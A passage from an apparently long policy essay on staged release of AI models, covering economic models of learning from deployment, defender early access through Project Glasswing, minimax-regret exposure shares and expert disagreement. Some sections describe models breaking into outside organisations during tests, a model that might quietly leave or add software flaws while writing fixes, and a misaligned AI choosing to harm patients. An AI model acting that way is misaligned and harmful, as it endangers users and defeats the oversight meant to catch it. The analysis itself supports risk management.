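Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms are discovered only when people use the technology. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals that period's share of full adoption, so a tenth of full adoption gives a 10% chance and full adoption makes discovery certain. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that AI is safe.

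If the planner can reverse adoption, the best choice is either full adoption at once or none. In the running example, full release gains 80 if A is right and loses 100 if B is right, and the two are equally likely. A stage at x = 0.1 that reveals no harm lowers the probability that B is right only from 50% to 47%. Full release still isn't worthwhile at that probability, so the stage brings an expected loss of 1 and no gain. A first release has to reach more than a quarter of full exposure to be better than delay. Full release is best, with an expected gain of 30 over the two periods, because the developer expects to lose 10 in the first period but then knows whether to continue.

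If the planner can't reverse adoption, learning has a more moderate effect. The table applies Gans's model to the running example, weighting both periods equally.

| Probability that B is right | Best first step without learning | Best first step with learning, if reversible | Best first step with learning, if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Full release | Full release | x = 0.6 |
| 45% | Delay | Full release | x = 0.49 |
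| 50% | Delay | Full release | Delay |

At 40%, the developer would release the model to everyone if it expected to learn nothing. It holds back because it expects to learn more and can't undo a release that turns out to be harmful. At 45%, it would delay if it expected to learn nothing, but instead it releases the model to about half the users to find out whether it is safe. At 50%, even the best partial release loses more than it gains.

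Acemoglu and Lensman favour patience and Gans often favours speed because they disagree about whether people must use a technology to learn about it. Each assumption suits some harms better than others. A laboratory can test whether a model can break into a simulated network without releasing the model to customers. Gans notes that such tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, AI might demotivate students at first but later give them new ways to learn, and a short laboratory test would miss the later effect.

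Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Releasing a model widely to learn about a harm can make sense if full use is certain to expose it. That assumption is much less plausible for a rare catastrophe, since B would still have a 45% chance of being right after a full release that caused no catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that use may speed up learning in some cases, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors.

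Others can also learn from a release without sharing its risk. Gans observes that countries benefit from evidence produced elsewhere, so each has too little reason to produce its own. Developers may have the same incentive to let a competitor release first, although competition for customers gives them a reason not to wait.

### An adaptive speed limit

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, information about a technology arrives both as it is scaled up and as time passes. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a firm decides in each period how far to scale it up. The firm can stop scaling but can't reverse it. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

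The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm will learn or how much risk the firm will accept. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across these possibilities. In each period, the regulator forbids the firm to scale the technology further than the regulator would if it were in charge and had only its own information. It updates the limit as evidence arrives. In the running example, the limit might be 0.1 in the first period, then rise to 1 if the stage shows that A is right and otherwise stay at 0.1.

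If the firm wants to go faster, the limit stops it. If the firm goes more slowly, it must have seen bad news or want to wait for more evidence. Society has more to lose than the firm if the technology is bad, so any reason for the firm to hold back is an even stronger reason for society. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it would by controlling the technology itself. It can't guarantee a better result, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

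Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of the rules with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator will never have reason to replace, provided the technology can take only a finite number of levels. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to change the rules may alter its behaviour to influence the change.

The theorem doesn't determine how fast the limit should rise. If the regulator learns a lot from use, it might allow a substantial early release, as in Gans's model. If it learns mostly from the passage of time, it might raise the limit slowly, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's. Learning can also require both use and time. A side effect may appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time, so a long trial with a thousand users and a short one with ten million could both miss it.

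In the formal model, the firm can't reverse its scaling, so the analysis fits published weights better than hosted access. A developer that can withdraw its AI model has more room to learn from use. In the two-period example with proportional harm, a stage that the developer can't withdraw has a total value of +16 instead of +19, because the first users keep the AI model even if B turns out to be right.

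Slower scaling can also give people time to reduce the harm, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a harmful technology can become safe over time, provided the regulator accounts for this when setting the limit.

In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling. Anthropic and Google later disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Koh and Sanguanmoo did not settle where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

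### Pilots as options

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a company deciding whether to adopt AI in its own business. The company can deploy it fully, run a pilot or wait. Full deployment brings benefits immediately, but the system may capture only part of the improvement in later models. Waiting lets the company see those models before it commits. A pilot does this too, and teaches the company skills that will make a later deployment more valuable.

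A pilot is better than waiting when the expected value of those skills exceeds the pilot's cost. In one of Tewari's examples, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098, because the installed system would capture only 20% of later improvements. At 80%, full deployment would be worth 0.358 and be the best choice. Faster progress can therefore make immediate commitment less attractive, but only if the company would struggle to upgrade its system. More uncertainty about future models makes both the pilot and waiting more valuable, because the company can decline to deploy if the models turn out badly.

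Tewari recommends deciding in advance which results would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot. A developer running a staged release could do the same, which would make it harder to explain away bad results under commercial pressure. But in Tewari's model, the pilot builds a known amount of skill and provides no information about whether the technology is dangerous, so the model doesn't show how much a developer would learn about A's and B's estimates.

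It also leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. The company can lose only what it spends on a pilot, so a cheap pilot looks safe. In Tewari's example, the pilot is worth 0.103 more to the company than waiting. If the pilot's expected harm to other people exceeded 0.103, society would be better off if the company waited. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, presents the numbers as illustrations. For a developer releasing a dangerous model, harm to outsiders could be far greater than anything the developer spends on the pilot. With indivisible harm, a stage at x = 0.1 has an expected harm of 110, however little the developer spends.

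## Early access for defenders

A developer may have good reason to stage a release even if it expects to learn nothing from the first stage. If the danger is that attackers will use the model to find software flaws, the developer can give it first to the people who maintain that software. They can then repair flaws before attackers get the model, which lowers the harm of the full release.

### The value of a head start

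Suppose giving defenders a head start reduces the benefits from 100 to 90, because everyone else has to wait, and adds no risk of its own. The table shows the value of early access followed by full release.

| Share of the risk that defenders remove | Adviser A (2%) | Average (11%) | Adviser B (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +70 | −20 | −110 |
| 30% | +76 | +13 | −50 |
| 60% | +82 | +46 | +10 |
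| Better of immediate full release and delay | +80 | 0 | 0 |

If defenders remove 60% of the risk, A and B both prefer early access over the immediate full release or delay they would otherwise recommend, although their estimates of the probability of catastrophe still differ tenfold. Early access is then the best option if the initial probability is between about 1.7% and 22.5%. Immediate full release is best below that range, and delay is best above it. If defenders remove only 30% of the risk, the range narrows to between 3.3% and 12.9%. Both advisers' estimates fall outside it, so neither prefers early access.

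Repairing 60% of the flaws may remove much less than 60% of the risk, because an attacker may need only one of those that remain. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others. If a program has ten flaws and its maintainers repair six, the chance that the attacker finds at least one falls from 40% to 19%. If it has 100 flaws and they repair 60, the chance falls only from 99% to 87%.

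### Liability and the attacker's response

Defenders also need a reason to use the time well. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies how to combine early access with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. In the model, a bank and an attacker search for the same unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. A head start gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack begins, and liability determines how much effort the bank puts into using that time.

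Gans finds that partial liability can be better than making the bank pay for all the harm, even when the bank has a head start, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws has a reason to hurry. Suppose higher liability makes the bank spend 10 more on defence, which would prevent 15 of expected harm if the attacker didn't react. If the attacker speeds up and the reduction in harm shrinks to 6, the extra spending exceeds the harm it prevents.

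Stronger incentives can work during the head start, while the attacker is still excluded. The best level of liability therefore stays the same or rises as the head start gets longer, and full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But everyone else loses the benefits of access during the delay, so the best policy may be a shorter head start with partial liability. The more valuable broad access is, the stronger the case can be for shortening the head start and reducing liability together.

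The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage access or release it immediately, depending on how these effects balance. If the model helps both sides search faster, staged access becomes best in more circumstances, but the head start is not necessarily longer. The policy results assume that the bank is not very vulnerable initially, so they may not apply to software with hundreds of undiscovered flaws.

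### Repair against attack

Defenders usually have more work to do than attackers. Landolt and colleagues model a race in which the defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack. They estimate each side's weekly chance of completing each step with Claude Mythos Preview and with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Their figures imply these average times for a single flaw:

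| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack ready after | Repair shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both sides | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender only | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both but widens the attacker's lead from about one week to three. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender about two weeks ahead, if the head start lasts long enough. Users then take about nine more weeks to install the repair. Releasing the repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

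Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks for two flaws at once and about half that for one. These figures are weak guides to an actual release date because they depend on an assumed penalty for delay and on success rates from a panel of AI-simulated security experts. The order of events is more informative, because many users will be unprotected if the head start ends before they install the repairs.

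### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this approach with Mythos Preview. Its launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners and says some had already used the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

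The partners quickly found more flaws than people could handle. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after one month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used the model to look for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. By 22 May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

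Anthropic's public dashboard tracks open-source flaws of every severity, including some that other Claude models found. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
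| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share repaired doubled, but the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog isn't real, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports to maintainers without an outside check, and Anthropic may also have missed some repairs. But the table's backlog excludes flaws Anthropic has found but not yet reported, and the dashboard doesn't show how many users have installed the repairs.

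Outsiders have questioned the company's figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 repairs on the dashboard but 202 in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own data. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that the company withheld details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic withheld them on the grounds that publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but withholding them also makes the programme hard to check while it is running.

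### Evidence from public records

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of software flaws instead of Anthropic's counts. It compares 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic bars from its models, over the six months before and after the launch. Disclosures by the Glasswing companies rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese group, or 36 more flaws per company each month. Relative to 26 large companies outside China, the rise was about 40%, though that comparison ends in May. As with the flaws that Epoch AI counted, free usage credits may explain some of the increase.

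Companies repaired flaws reported by one outside programme about as quickly as before. This is consistent with the open-source backlog, because large companies can pay staff to repair their own code. The finding covers only flaws that companies had repaired and disclosed. Mosk estimates about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 companies. At that rate, publishing 10,000 flaws would take almost two years.

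The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not detectably change. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the disclosed flaws, mainly because more flaws had been disclosed. The data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk notes that many of the attacks seen by September were probably prepared before Glasswing began, so a benefit might take longer to appear. So far the study gives good evidence that early access helped companies find and disclose more flaws, but not that it reduced harm.

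Early access also affected software outside the programme. Independent researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Part of the decline may have begun earlier. If the shift is real, companies without access gained some protection because researchers expected to find less in Glasswing code and examined theirs instead.

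### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. The nearest rivals were behind at first. On a test of building working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, according to figures Mosk collected.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, but with safeguards against hacking. GPT-5.6 followed later in June, at first only for selected partners. Within about six months of Glasswing's launch, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which later solved AISI's hardest simulated network. Astra also has safeguards, so public access did not necessarily give attackers its full abilities. A model with downloadable weights would end defenders' head start more completely, because users can remove its safeguards.

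The 168-day head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated would have ended around 22 September. Garrity checked the dashboard that month and found 421 repaired open-source flaws, out of more than 26,000 that Anthropic's models had flagged. Many of the flagged flaws may be false alarms or minor, but maintainers were still far from finished.

### Conditions for a useful head start

The developer first has to identify the defenders. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. Defenders often need to inspect malicious software or reproduce an attack, and CTech warns that safeguards which judge only the text of a request may block this work. Checking users' identities can help. A developer can fairly easily confirm that Mozilla maintains Firefox, but would find it harder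 to vet thousands of small security firms.

A short list also leaves out many organisations that need protection. An opinion article in American Banker argues that about 50 participants cannot represent a financial system that includes community banks, credit unions and payment processors. These firms benefit when Microsoft repairs Windows, but those repairs do not fix flaws in software the firms wrote themselves. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools. In October it opened a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

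Wider access makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200, and almost 100% with 10,000. Anthropic requires new partners to meet security standards, which should lower the chance for each one. But vetting partners cannot stop a competitor from building a similar model, which attackers may be able to use without a leak.

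Defenders also have to repair flaws faster than attackers find them, and access to a model doesn't guarantee that. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but cures nobody. It argues that governments should choose which defenders to help first, pay for tools that those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. A hospital with old equipment and no security team may gain little from access to Mythos. Liability might not help much either, since it gives the hospital a stronger reason to repair flaws but not the staff to do it.

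### Biology

Ee and Kraprayoon expect head starts to matter in biology too, although the timing will differ. AI companies already restrict some biological models, such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, but this helps defenders catch up only if they can build protection in the meantime. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, tested in trials and manufactured, and then reach people willing to take it. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was exceptionally fast.

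People defending against biological attacks also may not know which disease to prepare for, and a vaccine for one virus may do nothing against another. Fixing a software flaw, by contrast, stops every attacker from using it. Better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases protect against more threats, but six months of early access to an AI model would not be enough time to put them in place everywhere.

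A longer head start can make up for slower defences, but it loses more value and gives competitors more time to catch up. In the running example, suppose defenders still remove 60% of the risk, but the longer wait lowers the value of early access by 30 instead of 10. A then values early access at +62 and prefers immediate release at +80, while B values early access at −10 and prefers delay, although both would have accepted the shorter wait.

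### Misconduct by the model

Early access gives defenders a head start because they can use the model while attackers can't. It doesn't provide this protection when the risk is that the model itself may act against people's wishes. It could even put the model where misconduct would do the most damage. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Many partners use the model to write fixes, and a model working against them could leave a flaw in place or add a new one.

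Early access could still reduce some of this danger. The Claude and Gemini models that broke into outside companies during tests had to get past those companies' security, and once a flaw is fixed, neither a criminal nor a misbehaving model can exploit it. But like any limit on outside access, a head start for defenders doesn't prevent misconduct inside the developer's own systems. Those systems need monitoring and access limits before the head start begins.

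## Dividing exposure when probabilities are unknown

To calculate the expected value of a release, a committee has to decide how likely each adviser is to be right. The two-period example gave A and B an even chance, but a real committee may have no evidence for that figure or any other. In *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, Charles Manski (2023) uses the term "ambiguity" for situations in which a decision-maker can list the possible states of the world but can't credibly attach probabilities to them. A committee might accept that the probability of a catastrophe could be A's 2% or B's 20%, but refuse to say how likely each figure is to be correct.

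Manski has argued for two decades that applying a new policy to only part of the population can make sense when nobody knows whether it is better than the old one. If this argument holds for AI models, it would justify a partial release even when harm is proportional to exposure and the developer expects to learn nothing.

### X-pox

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), Manski imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everyone and kills anyone who goes untreated. Researchers have two treatments and know that one works, but not which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save everyone or no one. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half will survive.

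Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005) gives an earlier version of the example in which one treatment has a 70% chance of being the right one. Giving it to everyone saves the most people on average, but carries a 30% chance that everybody dies. An agency that considers each halving of the number of survivors equally bad would give that treatment to only 70% of people. If people chose for themselves, each would take it, and the population would face a 30% risk of extinction even though nobody had decided that it should.

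Dividing the population is more attractive if the disease arrives in two waves, because the agency can learn from the first wave which treatment works and save everyone in the second.

### The minimax-regret share

In this theory, regret is the gap between what an option achieves and what the best available option would have achieved. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

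Suppose the status quo has a known value W. An innovation is worth at least L and at most U, and W lies between them. A planner gives the innovation to a share x of the population. If it turns out to be worth U, the people who went without it have missed out, and the regret is (1 − x)(U − W). If it turns out to be worth L, the people who got it are worse off, and the regret is x(W − L). Raising x shrinks one regret and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

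(1 − x)(U − W) = x(W − L)

Solving for x gives the share that should get the innovation:

x = (U − W)/(U − L)

The share is always between 0 and 1 when either policy could be the better one. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) defends the rule by arguing that a choice whose largest regret is small performs nearly as well as the best choice in every possible state.

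The planner can recalculate the share as evidence arrives. Manski's 2009 paper illustrates this with an invented school district considering a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. Without the programme, pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years. With it, the average could be anything from 0 to 4, so the district gives the programme to (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0) = 32.5% of pupils. A year later, 90% of the pupils who took the programme have passed their first grade. The four-year average for everyone who took it must therefore be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share for the next group of pupils rises to (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9) = 40%.

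| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share of new pupils who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1 |

This looks like a staged release, and Manski's 2005 paper proposes something similar for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration could cap a new drug's sales and raise the cap as the evidence improved, instead of approving or rejecting the drug outright. But the school district is certain to have its answer within four years, and it picks pupils at random, so their results apply to everyone else. A developer that starts with vetted partners can't be certain when it will have an answer, and because it didn't pick them at random, their results may not apply to other users.

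One ethical objection to random selection is that it treats people in identical positions differently. Manski replies that a lottery gives everyone the same chance, and that democracies accept random selection for jury service and tax audits. A developer that chooses its own partners can't use that defence, because it doesn't give every candidate the same chance.

### The running example under three rules

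In the running example, delay is worth W = 0, while full release is worth U = 80 if A is right and L = −100 if B is right. With proportional harm, the formula gives an exposure of 80/180, or about 0.44.

| Exposure | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (delay) | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 25 | 60 |
| 0.44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 75 | 75 |
| 1 (full release) | 0 | 100 | 100 |

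A and B can accept this calculation without agreeing on a probability, as long as they agree that either of them could be right. Manski suggests this may also make a political compromise easier.

By contrast, when harm is proportional to exposure, maximising expected value still means choosing an extreme. Full release is better if A has more than a 56% chance of being right, and delay is better if the chance is lower. At exactly 56%, every level of exposure has the same expected value.

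Maximin, another rule that needs no probabilities, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It chooses delay because delay is the only option that can't lose anything. It would choose delay even if release could gain 1,000 and lose only 1, which is why Manski calls the rule ultra-conservative.

A trivial difference can also decide the choice under maximin, as Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. Suppose a competitor's model might cause a disaster whatever the developer does, with a loss of 5,000 if the developer delays and 5,001 if it releases. Maximin then chooses delay to avoid the extra loss of 1, even if release would gain 80 in every other case. Minimax regret treats the difference as a regret of 1.

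### When dividing the users doesn't divide the harm

If the health agency gives half the population the wrong treatment for x-pox, the other half still survives. The formula relies on this separation between people who get the innovation and people who don't. Manski gives carbon emissions as a case where the separation fails. A government could set different rules for different firms, but carbon from any of them warms the whole planet.

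An attack using an AI model can likewise hit a hospital that has never used the model. Serving 44% of users may make a catastrophe less likely, but it doesn't confine the damage to 44% of the world. If B is right and harm is proportional, a release at 0.44 has about a 9% chance of causing the full loss of 1,000. The regret of 44 is an average over cases where this loss occurs and cases where it doesn't.

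The committee could instead measure regret by what actually happens. The regret from delay would then be at most 100, the benefit of a release that would have gone well. Full release could produce a regret of 900, and a partial release that ended in catastrophe would produce even more, because it would bring less benefit. Under minimax regret, the committee would then choose delay. The 0.44 share therefore depends on treating the advisers' estimates, rather than the catastrophe itself, as the unknown.

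Effects on other people don't always rule out a middle choice. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, extends the result to many problems in which one person's outcome depends on how others are treated. Applying minimax regret to the four harm curves used earlier, and again treating the estimates as the unknown, gives these choices:

| Shape of harm | Exposure chosen | Largest regret |
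|---|---|---|
| Convex (h = x²) | 0.61 | 26 |
| Proportional | 0.44 | 44 |
| Saturating (h = √x) | 0.20 | 69 |
| Indivisible | 0 (delay) | 80 |

The result for saturating harm should make a committee suspicious of minimax regret, because at least one of the extremes, full release or delay, has a higher expected value than a release at 0.20, whatever A's chance of being right. Minimax regret picks 0.20 only because it limits the larger of two possible mistakes.

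Even that advantage disappears when harm is indivisible. A release at exposure x is worth 100x − 20 if A is right and 100x − 200 if B is right. The largest regret is 80 for delay, 100 for full release, and 200 − 100x for any partial release, which is more than 100. Serving 44% of users, which looked best with proportional harm, now has a largest regret of 156, much worse than either extreme.

This is consistent with Manski's theorem, because his 2005 proof assumes that regret changes smoothly as the share rises, whereas indivisible harm makes regret jump with the first user. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, also makes an exception for large fixed costs, and indivisible harm acts like such a cost.

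### Who sets the bounds

Minimax regret replaces probabilities with bounds, and the answer can depend heavily on them. With proportional harm, the running example gives very different shares under different assumptions:

| Probability of catastrophe | Loss from a catastrophe | L | U | Share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 12% | 1,000 | −20 | 80 | 0.80 | 16 |
| 2% to 20% | 1,000 | −100 | 80 | 0.44 | 44 |
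| 0% to 100% | 1,000 | −900 | 100 | 0.10 | 90 |
| 2% to 20% | 1,000 to 100,000 | −19,900 | 80 | 0.004 | 80 |

As L falls, the share approaches zero. In the last row, the developer would serve about 40,000 of ten million users. This is nominally a middle option, but its largest regret is almost the same as that of delay. For a danger such as human extinction, where people may not agree on any lower bound, the formula gives little practical guidance beyond delay.

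Only the extreme estimates affect the share. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner chooses a single quantity, such as exposure, at most two scenarios determine the answer. If ten more advisers put the probability at 3%, the share would stay at 0.44, although most people would regard their estimates as evidence for A. One adviser who exaggerated could change the share a lot. If B said 40% instead of 20%, L would be −300 and the share would fall to 0.21.

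Manski replies that every method needs assumptions and that this one at least makes their effect visible. He recommends starting with weak assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, then adding stronger ones and seeing how the conclusion changes, much as a reader can do by going up the table from the third row. He also warns that narrower bounds reduce regret only if the assumptions behind them are true, so a committee would gain nothing by choosing the top row because it liked a share of 0.80.

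A committee can use partial knowledge of the probabilities without settling on exact figures. Anderson and Zachary describe a version of the rule that covers every probability the planner regards as possible. If the committee agrees only that B has at most a 25% chance of being right, the result is full release, with an expected regret of at most 25. The share stays at 0.44 if the committee can agree only on an upper limit of 50%.

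### The effect of options nobody chooses

Suppose the committee has ruled out partial releases. The largest regret is 100 for full release and 80 for delay, so delay is the minimax regret choice. Someone then proposes publishing the weights, which would be worth +130 if A is right and −200 if B is right.

| Option | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 130 | 0 | 130 |
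| Full hosted release | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Publishing the weights | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The proposal to publish the weights switches the decision from delay to full release, even though nobody chooses to publish them. Anderson and Zachary warn that this lets people manipulate the process, for instance when a planner is choosing among projects that firms have proposed. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that maximin doesn't have this weakness, because adding or removing an option doesn't change how it ranks the others.

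Minimax regret is harder to manipulate than the example might suggest. *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every state can't change the choice. The proposal to publish the weights matters only because it would be the best option if A were right. If the developer could actually publish them, delay would mean giving up a possible 130, and arguably that loss should count. A committee can limit manipulation by agreeing on which options are realistic before anyone calculates regrets.

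Manski is less troubled by the objection because he judges a rule by the results it produces in the decision at hand, not by whether its choices would be consistent across hypothetical sets of options. This won't convince anyone who thinks a rational choice between delay and release can't depend on a rejected third option.

### Delegating to an AI whose aims are unknown

An organisation that uses its own model internally has to decide how much to let the model do, possibly without knowing whether it shares the organisation's aims. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, analyse this problem using the example of a hospital that can let an AI choose which patients get a risky treatment. A treated patient who benefits counts as +1, one who is harmed as −1, and an untreated patient as 0. The AI is trying either to maximise the total or to minimise it. The hospital can't tell which, and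 knows only what share of each group of patients would benefit.

Suppose 40% of a group would benefit from treatment and the rest would be harmed. Without the AI, the hospital should treat nobody, for a score of 0. With the AI, it could fix the number of treatments and let the AI choose the patients. If it allows treatment for 40% of the group, an aligned AI picks everyone who would benefit and scores +0.4 per person in the group, while a misaligned one picks only people who would be harmed and scores −0.4. Allowing 20% gives +0.2 or −0.2. The limit is useful because without it, a misaligned AI could treat everyone who would be harmed and score −0.6.

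Every gain in the best case thus brings an equal loss in the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this always holds when the hospital can limit only the number of treatments and has no bounds on what the AI's data might reveal about individual patients. They suppose that the hospital maximises a weighted average of its best and worst cases. It should then rely on the AI fully if it puts more weight on the best case and not at all if it puts more on the worst, because no intermediate limit does better than both of these options.

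Minimax regret would lead to the 20% limit in the same situation, because the regret would then be 0.2 whichever kind of AI the hospital had. The running example has the same structure. With proportional harm, a committee that used a weighted average of the best and worst cases would choose full release if the worst case got less than 44% of the weight, and delay if it got more. The argument for partial release depends on wanting to limit regret, so a committee that doesn't want to do that has no reason to accept it.

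A middle option can be better than both extremes if the hospital also limits what the AI knows. Suppose the AI's data identify a quarter of the group as certain to benefit and show the same 20% chance of benefit for everyone else. The hospital allows treatment for a quarter of the group. An aligned AI treats the patients who are certain to benefit and scores +0.25. A misaligned one treats the same number of other patients, a fifth of whom benefit anyway, so it scores only −0.15. A hospital that put 55% of the weight on the worst case would value this arrangement at +0.03, compared with −0.04 for full reliance and 0 for none.

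The data help because they can show that treatment will benefit a patient but not that it will harm one, and a misaligned AI would need to identify the patients who will be harmed to do the most damage. When most of a group would benefit, the hospital should instead restrict evidence that treatment is certain to help.

Fudenberg and Liang also find that the hospital should rely on the AI most for patients whose need for treatment is least clear from the hospital's own information. In their example, treatment would help 52% of patients aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75, and 10% of those over 75. As the hospital becomes more worried about the worst case, it stops relying on the AI for the oldest group first and the youngest group last.

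A developer could cap how many decisions an AI makes, which is like the limit on treatments and may reduce gains and losses together. Restricting the AI's information may remove more of the danger than of the benefit, but the developer has to know what the information could reveal. Fudenberg and Liang assume the hospital knows this and leave open how it would find out. They also leave open what happens if the hospital can learn about the AI over time, or if the AI's aims are only partly wrong.

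*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers AI systems whose values differ from their users' to varying degrees. It finds that handing over every decision requires almost perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds of task can be rational even with moderate misalignment if the AI is sufficiently better informed or can do enough things that people can't.

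## Averaging, voting and vetoes among advisers

Minimax regret lets a committee choose an exposure without deciding how likely each adviser is to be right, but one extreme estimate can change the result. A committee can instead average its advisers' opinions, put the options to a vote, or give some advisers a veto. The same opinions can lead to full release under one method and delay under another.

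### How far experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Most of the people Field contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answers to four of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
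|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-beating AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field finds two overlapping clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a tool that people can control, and in the other, it is an agent that they may not be able to control. Of all respondents, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks were overstated, so some must have agreed with both statements.

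Many respondents did not know the main arguments for concern. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the scepticism, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Reading a short passage on AI risk barely changed respondents' answers.

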